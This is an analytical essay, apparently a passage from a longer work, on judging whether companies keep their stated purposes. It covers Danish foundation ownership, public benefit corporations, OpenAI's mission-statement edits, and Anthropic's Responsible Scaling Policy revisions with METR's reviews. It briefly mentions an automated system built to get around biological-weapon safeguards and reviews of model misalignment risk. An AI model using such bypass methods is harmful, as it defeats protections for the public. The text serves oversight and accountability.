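The most durable examples come from Denmark, where foundations control some of the country's largest companies. These industrial foundations are nonprofits without owners or members. Each holds enough votes to control a business, usually because the founder gave it his shares, and its charter governs what it may do with them. Because the foundation has no owners, nobody can buy it, and a bidder can buy the company only if the foundation agrees to sell.

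The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and it still controls Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but roughly three-quarters of the votes. Novo Nordisk's ownership structure is the closest established model for the OpenAI Foundation, which also has power over the board while holding a minority of the shares.

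Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these companies for decades. In 2018 he and three colleagues found that the companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish firms. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that those listed in Copenhagen performed no worse financially than other listed companies. These findings seriously challenge the view that a business must answer to profit-seeking owners to stay efficient.

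The survival rate of foundation-controlled companies is weaker evidence about purpose. Founders are more likely to endow a foundation with a company that is already thriving, which would raise the survival rate even if foundations did nothing to help. A company can also survive for a century without doing much good. Novo Nordisk raised the American list price of its insulin for years, as did rivals without a controlling foundation, and announced cuts of up to 75% only in 2023, under political pressure. Its foundation kept control throughout and gave more grants to science as profits grew. Diabetics who paid for their own insulin would have judged the company's public benefit differently from the scientists who received those grants.

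In 2007, when Carlsberg needed money for a large takeover, its foundation obtained permission to let its stake fall below half of the share capital, provided it kept a majority of the votes. In 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, its foundation pressed for a new board, and the chairman and six other directors left. The Novo Nordisk Foundation was able and willing to force out sitting directors, but it did so to rescue the business. Neither episode required a foundation to give up a large profit for its purpose.

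Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, adopted a similar structure in September 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to a trust set up to protect the company's values. The other 98%, which carry no votes, went to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. The company was worth about $3 billion. Chouinard had considered selling it or taking it public, but he doubted that a new owner would keep its values, and he thought even well-meaning public companies face too much pressure for quick profits.

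Patagonia had a large advantage over the AI companies because it didn't need investors. The family could give the shares away because the business paid for itself. The structure is also largely untested so far, since members of the family still help run the trust. It will face a harder test when people who never knew the founder hold the votes and the company has a few bad years.

### How the choice of cases changes the base rate

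The table groups the cases by the kind of protection each company had. A case counts as tested if keeping the promise or the protection openly conflicted with money, ownership or strategy.

| Protection | Company | Tested? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside certificate | Etsy | Yes, by investors wanting growth | Given up in 2017 |
| Published promise | Google | Yes, by demand for defence work | Weapons pledge removed in 2025; breach of the motto disputed |
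| Agreement with the owner | DeepMind | Yes, by Google's wish for control | Independence refused in 2021 |
| PBC, private | xAI | Not known | Status dropped in 2024 |
| PBC, private | Inflection | Yes, by Microsoft's offer | Status kept; most staff left in 2024 |
| PBC, listed | Allbirds | Yes, by business failure | Status dropped in 2026 |
| PBC, listed | Laureate | Unclear | Status kept; most of the network sold |
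| PBC, listed | Lemonade, Veeva, Warby Parker | No | Status kept as of 2026 |
| PBC, listed | Coursera, Vital Farms | No | Status kept as of 2025 |
| Foundation with most votes | Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk | Partly, over funding and strategy | Control kept |
| Trust with all votes | Patagonia | No | Control kept |

The share of companies that ended up without protection for their purpose depends on which group is counted. The five cases that newspapers covered most were Etsy, Google, DeepMind, xAI and Inflection, and all five companies lost their protection, gave it up or never obtained it. Of the seven listed PBCs, one (14%) lost its status. None of the three companies under a foundation or trust lost its protection. In total, six of the fifteen companies (40%) ended up without that protection.

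Leaving out the untested cases raises the failure rate again, to 71%, because the protection failed in five of the seven companies that had at least a partial test. With so few cases, the rate depends heavily on how one counts them. Google made the decision in the DeepMind case as well as its own, so one could fairly count the two as a single failure, which would lower the rate to four in six. One could also leave out Novo Nordisk, because its foundation never had to choose between purpose and profit, which would instead raise the rate to five in six.

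A broken promise is more likely to make news than a board's decision to turn down a profitable but harmful product, which companies seldom announce. Compartamos became notorious because its share sale made insiders rich, but few people could name any of the hundreds of microfinance lenders in which researchers found no general drift. The 71% is therefore probably too high an estimate for companies that come under pressure, because some cases in which companies kept their promises never became public.

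The 14% is probably too low as a measure of mission drift. It counts only the loss of a legal status, which a company can keep while its purpose weakens, as Inflection did. The companies are also young, with sixteen of the twenty in Dammann's yearly table having begun trading as PBCs in 2021 or later. Drift can take years to appear, as it did with Google's weapons pledge, which would have looked secure for its first six years.

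The record therefore supports a range from about one in seven to five in seven, and the two ends measure different things. A single middle figure, such as 40%, would suggest more precision than fifteen hand-picked cases can provide. It would also average cases as different as a deleted pledge, a purpose that ended in bankruptcy and a Danish brewery. An assessor needs to know how a company with a particular kind of protection fares under a particular kind of pressure.

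The cases are more helpful on that narrower question. Protections that management or the existing owners could end on their own rarely survived a serious test. The protections that lasted longest put the votes where no investor could buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic have borrowed parts of this design, which is a reason to start the estimate nearer the lower end of the range. But the foundation-owned companies and Patagonia mostly paid for their growth out of profits, and Carlsberg's foundation loosened its own rules when the brewery needed outside capital for one takeover. Both AI companies have needed far more outside money than Carlsberg did for that takeover, which raises the estimate again. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay shortly before Anthropic's listing that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

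## Recording the promises and counting which were kept

Outsiders could see exactly when Google dropped its weapons pledge because Google had published it in specific terms. Most statements of purpose are vaguer, and companies edit them. An assessor should list a company's promises before looking at what the company did, because anyone who already knows the outcome tends to remember the promises that fit it.

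### Making the list

Each entry should give the date, the exact words, who said them and to whom. The audience matters because executives speak differently to job applicants, tax officials and investors, and only some of those people can sue. The assessor should also save a copy of the source page, since the company may later change or remove it.

It then helps to sort the entries into binding promises, conditional promises, stated goals and impressions given in private. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is its published policy on what safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and it has examples of the first three. In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic said it would publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. This promise is binding in the sense that it names an act and a deadline and has no conditions. Anthropic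 also made conditional commitments, which apply only when it can be confident that competing developers are doing the same. It also announced a roadmap of safety improvements and called the items on it "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

Critics can easily mistake a goal on Anthropic's roadmap for a promise. Anthropic does not break a promise if it misses such a goal. But it also said it would openly grade its own progress, and it would break that promise if it missed a goal and didn't disclose it.

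Whether anyone can enforce a promise is a separate question, and the answer can change. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own published safety framework, so a commitment that a company made voluntarily may now be legally binding. It is still unclear what counts as a violation.

Escape clauses are easy to miss, especially when people quote a promise without the sentence that follows it. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to start helping it. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and gave only a typical condition for triggering the promise, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the clause omits this condition.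 OpenAI also decides which rivals share its values, so it could compete indefinitely without clearly breaking the promise.

Because broken promises make news more often than kept ones, a list made from press cuttings will make almost any company look faithless.

Impressions given in private conversations are the hardest to record. Anthropic's leaders reportedly led some early supporters to believe that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capability, but people dispute what the leaders said. Non-disparagement agreements can keep former employees from describing such conversations. The assessor can log the claim with the name of the person who made it, but should not count it as a broken promise until someone provides the wording of the promise.

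### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

Readers can trace how OpenAI's mission changed because the old versions are on record. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to describe its mission every year on a tax form, and the tax authority can use that description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording for 2016 to 2024 and shows every edit.

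| Tax year | What changed | Mention of safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | First version | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | Dropped the wish to work as part of a larger community and share plans openly | Same | Yes |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" became "humanity" | Same | Yes |
| 2021 | OpenAI would now build general-purpose AI itself | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
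| 2022–2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Both "safely" and "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2024 | Cut to one sentence | None | No |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the last change while reading the form for 2024, which came out in November 2025. By then OpenAI had completed the restructuring that removed the caps on investors' returns. He wrote that the changes "explicitly signal that OpenAI is making its profits a higher priority" than safety. He also objected that because neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's now mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

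OpenAI said it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". It said "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity. Its website still describes safety as part of the work the mission requires.

The dates partly support OpenAI. The single sentence on the 2024 form, that its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", uses almost the same words as the Charter OpenAI had published six years before. For much of that time, OpenAI gave the public one mission statement and the tax authority another. The tax version was arguably less accurate, because it still included language about freedom from financial return years after OpenAI had begun to take investors' money.

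The word "safely" also appeared in fewer filings than the headlines suggested. Gioino writes that it was in every earlier filing, but in the wordings she reproduces, it appears only in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 also includes it. She reproduces six versions, which makes five changes, not six. Yet OpenAI did promise safe AI in some form in every filing before 2024, so the critics are right that it removed something that had been there from the start.

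OpenAI's explanation accounts for the sentence it kept, but doesn't explain why it left out the phrase about building safe AGI. It had included that phrase when it announced its mission in 2019, and it could have put both halves on the form. The edit is weak evidence about anyone's intentions, since a lawyer may have just shortened the text. It is better evidence that OpenAI has become harder to hold to account, because a public authority can use the form against it and the phrase is no longer there.

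### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have checked the promises of many companies at once. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and nine more companies signed later. The companies promised, among other things, to have people try to break their models before release, to protect the models from theft and to study risks to society.

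Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough proof and 0 otherwise. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team then settled the rest.

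OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. The average was 53%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%.

A company could keep a promise and still score 0 for it, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The problem is worst for protection against theft, where companies have good reason to keep their methods secret. Eleven companies scored 0 on it and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies could have earned at most two of the three points each, which would make the average 21%.

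A company's score can also be better than its conduct. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they had no models that produced either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Inflection earned a point that OpenAI and Anthropic did not, for empowering its trust and safety team, in a year when most of its staff left for Microsoft.

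At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. The simplest way to track this promise is to count the frameworks. Twelve of the twenty companies (60%) had published one by December 2025. Even this count needs judgement, since xAI met the deadline only with a draft and published its final version six months later, and some of the eight without a framework, such as Inflection, were no longer competing to build the most advanced models.

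A company can publish a weak framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to applying older industries' standards to a young one.

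For anyone recording promises, their most useful finding is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Often it was unclear who had the final decision. Several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some had weakened commitments between versions without explaining why. Such loose wording makes a framework hard to break, and also makes it hard for an assessor to show that the company has kept it.

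Stelling and colleagues measured whether companies had written commitments down, not whether they kept them, and warn that the two may differ. Anthropic's 80% and 34% are therefore compatible, since it had published proof for most of what it told the White House, but its own policy was far less definite than an airline's would be. The 34% describes an earlier version of that policy, the RSP, and not the one now in force, because Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped its commitment to pause.

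The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines both kinds of evidence. A panel of experts grades companies on dozens of indicators in six areas, including written policies, legal structure and conduct. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. A single grade makes companies easy to compare, but readers can't tell from it whether a company has good rules that it ignores or poor rules that it follows. The index also depends on what companies disclose, which led to its mistake about xAI's legal status.

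### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

All of these scorecards were made without access to companies' private data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, got such access in 2026 for one of Anthropic's commitments.

Anthropic set a threshold in its RSP for the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, because every other danger could then develop very quickly. In the February version, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's plan for that stage included ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of critical development work. The company therefore had a reason to prefer an estimate of less than a twofold speedup, whether or not that influenced anyone.

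In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion about automated research in its February risk report (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR noted that answers to such surveys are unreliable, and that research could speed up a great deal before AI did all of it.

Anthropic changed the threshold in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the new version's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

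In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

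In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But Anthropic kept its doubt private. The threshold depends on what the company expects as well as what it observes, so readers needed to know about that doubt to judge whether the threshold was near.

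On the same day, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, its staff had examined internal training data and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in speed.

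Exact wording matters here as much as it does in a promise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but it leaves out the limit to well-specified tasks. METR's starting point also differs from the one in the RSP. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so a doubling since then could be less than double its fastest earlier rate.

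Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the RSP, acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the company had already crossed the threshold based on the observed evidence.

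This episode produces several entries with different results. Anthropic kept its promise to publish a risk report. It also met its aim of having outsiders review the report, although the terms were not always good. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) separately reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review. It did not use the veto, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. "Partly kept" seems fair for candour about the threshold. Whether Anthropic does what it planned for this stage is a separate entry, and a few weeks were too short to judge it.

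In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing a lot that it did not have to. But he also argues that a developer should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless. That is a sensible rule for assessors too, because a threshold does not bind a company that can decide afterwards which crossings matter.

### How the percentage depends on the doubtful cases

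Suppose an assessor logs 20 promises by one company. The company kept nine, partly kept four and broke three, and outsiders can't check the other four. The share counted as kept then depends on how the assessor treats the partly kept promises and the ones that can't be checked.

| Partly kept | Unverifiable | Calculation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as broken | Count as broken | 9 of 20 | 45% |
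| Count as broken | Leave out | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Count as half | Leave out | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| Leave out | Leave out | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Count as kept | Count as kept | 17 of 20 | 85% |

A critic could quote 45% and the company's press office 85%, and both figures would be correctly calculated. A journalist who had heard of only the three broken promises and one kept promise would arrive at 25%. Splitting promises into parts also changes the result. If the assessor divides one kept promise into five separate duties, all of them kept, the strictest figure rises from 45% to 54%, although the company has done nothing more. In the White House study, seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and only three cover protection against theft, so a company gains more from reporting thoroughly than from protecting its model well.

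Wang and colleagues in effect treated unverifiable promises as failures. This is a harsh way to judge conduct, but it gives companies a reason to publish proof. An assessor looking for drift does better to report the four counts separately and track how the unverifiable group changes from year to year. Companies can often shrink that group by publishing more. Even on protection against theft, at least one company had published proof for each of the three indicators, so the eleven that scored 0 could probably have disclosed something without helping a thief.

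## Working out why a promise was changed

A promise that a company withdraws before having to act on it is hard to count as either kept or broken. The most important example is Anthropic's commitment, made in September 2023, to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, when by its own account the need to pause had not yet arisen. Critics blamed the profit motive, while Anthropic said it had learned what worked. Both explanations are consistent with the change itself, so an assessor has to look for evidence that would fit only one of them.

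### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What happened | What an assessor should expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | Leaders never meant to keep the promise | No preparations for keeping it; private messages from the time that contradict it |
| Self-deception | Leaders meant it, then let their interests steer their reasoning | Detailed arguments, made in private as well as in public, that nearly always favour the company |
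| Careless wording | Leaders meant something weaker or vaguer than they said | Early disputes about the meaning; prompt corrections; some slips that bind the company more tightly than it wanted |
| Pressure | Leaders would keep the promise if they thought they could afford to | Changes that follow a rival's progress or a need for money; similar retreats at other companies |
| New facts | Leaders learned something that made the promise a poor way to serve its purpose | A discovery that postdates the promise; a replacement with the same purpose |

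Several of these explanations can be true at once, since people inside a company may support the same change for different reasons. Five checks help tell them apart.

The easiest sign of sincerity to check is whether the company announced the change, because leaders who want to deceive people would prefer that nobody noticed it. But announcing a change to a famous promise proves little, since outsiders would notice anyway. Whether the company announces small edits to obscure clauses is often better evidence.

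The timing of a change can also indicate why it was made. A company that loosens a promise in the week it takes effect immediately saves money or avoids trouble, but it gains little right away from revising a promise that doesn't yet bind it. Leaders can anticipate a burden, though, so the assessor should also ask how soon they expected it.

A company that revises its promises honestly should sometimes find that one was too weak and tighten it. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, eight changes in a row would all loosen promises only once in 256 times. The real chance is usually higher, because people who write an ambitious first draft mostly discover what they can't do. Even so, a run of changes that all favor the company's commercial interest is a warning sign of self-deception or pressure as much as of deceit.

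Someone who still cares about the purpose of a promise will look for another way to serve it, so the assessor should check what the company replaced the promise with. A replacement is most informative when it burdens the company about as much as the old promise would have.

The last check is whether leaders corrected false impressions before they wanted to change the promise. They often learn that people think a promise is firmer than it is. If they correct the misunderstanding while it still helps them recruit staff or reassure regulators, the original wording was probably just careless. If they wait until they want to withdraw the promise, they may have let the misunderstanding continue because it was useful.

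### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic built the first version of its RSP on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way, the company would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The models of 2023 needed ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It said it would pause if it could not put a level's safeguards in place before its models needed them.

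The policy also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, traces changes in the clause's wording. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen them if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

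Anthropic's notes on version 2.0 list its most notable changes but leave out the broader escape clause. They describe the company as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader who relied on the notes would have thought the promise was as firm as before.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.0 of its policy dropped that promise, a change that was also easy to miss because the company acknowledged it only in the notes to version 2.1, in March 2025. That May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. When Lovely (2025) asked about the missing definition for *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later pointed out that it had defined the capability level that would require ASL-4. Lovely replied that Anthropic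 had originally promised warning tests as well.

About a week before that release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The company explained that few employees could manage such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards. This may be right, but Anthropic cited no recent discovery to support the change. The change also had the worst timing of any in the policy's history, because the standard was days from taking effect.

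The launch of Opus 4 is also the best evidence that Anthropic had meant its early promises. By then, the policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic could not clearly show this for Opus 4, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. Leaders who never intended to keep the policy could have argued that the model was just below the threshold. Anthropic had also admitted small lapses. Its policy page records that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, blamed an ambiguous deadline, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026).

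### What Anthropic dropped and added in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in the same weeks as the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It withdrew the commitment to pause and turned its most demanding future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model.

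In exchange, Anthropic promised the regular risk reports and the roadmap of safety goals described earlier. The reports must cover some models that only employees use, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model partly by arguing that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Trust must both approve the report.

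Anthropic kept part of its commitment to delay. It said it would hold back a highly capable model until it could make a strong argument for the model's safety, but only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. It would also hold back if all its competitors at that level had strong safeguards and its own were worse. Neither condition seems likely to hold soon, because several companies are usually within months of one another and at least one is likely to be careless.

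Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

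This is a serious argument, but it was not new. Anthropic foresaw reckless competitors in 2023, which is why it wrote an escape clause. The change therefore needs another basis to count as a response to new facts.

Anthropic (2026) gave a better possible explanation for the change in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use that evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that paused on this evidence would have had trouble convincing others to join it.

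Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason. He said that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could have done Anthropic great damage, so he had felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he argued that when keeping a promise would be very damaging, the pressure to avoid triggering it distorts the measurement that triggers it. This is a good reason to redesign the promise, but it is also an insider's account of conditions in which people deceive themselves.

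### How the change fares on the five checks

Anthropic announced version 3.0 prominently and explained it at length, but people would have noticed the end of such a well-known commitment anyway. The company's poor handling of the broader escape clause in 2024 is more revealing.

Anthropic said it was changing its policy before its models reached the higher levels. This was true, but they were not far off. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model could fully automate a junior researcher's work. For such a model, the old policy would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for models that could dramatically accelerate research.

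Nine months later, just before its listing, Anthropic declared that it had met a reworded version of the higher threshold. People at the company had generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without a pause or a slowdown almost as drastic. Had the old policy still applied, Anthropic might have had to choose between pausing and invoking its escape clause in the month it sold shares to the public.

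Anthropic might also have avoided the choice. It based the November declaration on what it expected of future models, whereas the old threshold concerned what a particular model could do. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the day before the declaration, Anthropic had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

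Karnofsky had been arguing for the rewrite since February 2025, which is evidence against a sudden panic. He also thought that waiting until the last possible moment would set a worse example for other companies. The change came before the company reached the higher levels, but it was fairly late in practice, because the leadership already saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years.

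The direction of the changes is mixed, as the main edits since 2023 show.

| Version | Loosened | Tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Broader escape clause; no promise to define ASL-4 early; less frequent tests | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Acknowledged the loss of the ASL-4 promise | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Less protection against insiders | None |
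| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause; strongest security now a recommendation | Risk reports and roadmap |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees must receive the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material |

Since 2025, Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules that could delay a model and tightened the rules about disclosure. Disclosure costs the company less than delay, so this pattern suits its commercial interest, though not perfectly. In versions 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic made the threshold for faster research harder to meet, for instance by excluding cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, but it then declared the threshold met anyway.

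The replacements have had some substance. By April 2026 Anthropic had completed two goals on its roadmap, although one was only to launch some security research projects. In October it met a harder goal, which it had set itself, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had built an automated system for getting around its safeguards against biological weapons, and by its own assessment the system matched or beat the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try.

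Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last, and noted that no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. But they thought the replacement was weaker, because a pause would have been a credible alarm, and a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model would attract less attention. They suggested promises Anthropic could have made on its own at modest cost, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

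They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation than Anthropic was doing in March. By November its chief executive had moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists steps the company has voluntarily taken towards them.

Anthropic does worst on correcting false impressions. Many people believed the commitment to pause was unconditional, and Williams and Freund write that the company "failed to correct that impression". Karnofsky has accepted that Anthropic was responsible for it, and has said he was frustrated to see people treat the policy as untouchable. People inside the company therefore knew about the misunderstanding while it was helping Anthropic's reputation. On the company's account, it had let people overestimate its commitment since 2023. Some critics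 reject that account and say the promise was firm and Anthropic broke it in 2026.

An invented example shows how little such a mixed record may settle. An assessor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a company's leaders never meant a promise. She judges that deceivers would announce its withdrawal openly 30% of the time, and honest leaders 80%. She also judges that deceivers would leave a flattering misunderstanding alone 90% of the time, and honest leaders 40%. If she sees both the open announcement and the uncorrected misunderstanding, and treats them as independent, the chance of deceit becomes

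(0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 17%.

Two pieces of evidence that each looked telling have nearly cancelled out.

Deceit from the start is the weakest explanation for the change to the RSP, because Anthropic did substantial work to comply when the policy first bound it. Pressure fits well. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes leading companies progressively weakening their safety commitments "as profit incentives grow", and one company's character can't easily explain a retreat across the industry. The ambiguity of the tests was also a real discovery, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have found it so persuasive if it had been a reason to slow down.

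On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy. In it, the company states that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment requires a pause.

### The promise not to advance the frontier

There is no agreed text of what Anthropic's leaders told their early supporters, so changes are harder to establish than in a written policy, whose versions can be compared. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly came away from talking to Dario Amodei believing that the company had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capability. At least two other people reportedly formed a similar impression, one of them from a conversation in October 2022. As they understood it, Anthropic would build models near the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, so that rivals would have less reason to race.

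In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and its later models have regularly done the same. Some employees have since said that holding back was an early priority but never a commitment.

An investor who had heard Anthropic's public statements would reasonably have expected restraint. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had kept its first Claude model for research and released it only after the gap with other public models had narrowed. The same month Amodei said that developers shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than everyone else's, though he promised nothing about later years.

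Critics have listed six possible explanations. The investors may have read too much into what they heard, or Amodei may have expressed himself badly. He may have meant what he said and later changed his mind. He may have chosen open-ended words to reassure an important supporter without committing himself to anything. He may have lied, or he may have misled himself.

A simple mishearing is less likely because several listeners agree, unless they discussed what they heard with each other. Anthropic's early releases are consistent with the reported policy, since Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, but Anthropic may also have been unable to build anything better yet. If there was a policy, Anthropic never announced its end, so at best it changed its mind without saying so. Without the original words, nobody can tell whether the speaker phrased the promise poorly or was deliberately vague,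 which would reflect much worse on them.

One AI researcher objected that a long compilation of complaints against Anthropic, including the frontier complaint, mixed what its compiler knew with what he had inferred, and left unclear what standard he was applying. Supporting the claim that Anthropic is now as commercially focused as OpenAI, for example, would require figures on staff, computing power and executives' time. The objection is fair, since the compiler had presented one passage as the private words of an Anthropic employee and withdrew it when it proved to be another person's summary of a conversation. But the frontier complaint still stands, because the reported impressions do not depend on that passage. An assessor should keep what the listeners report separate from any theory about Amodei's motives.

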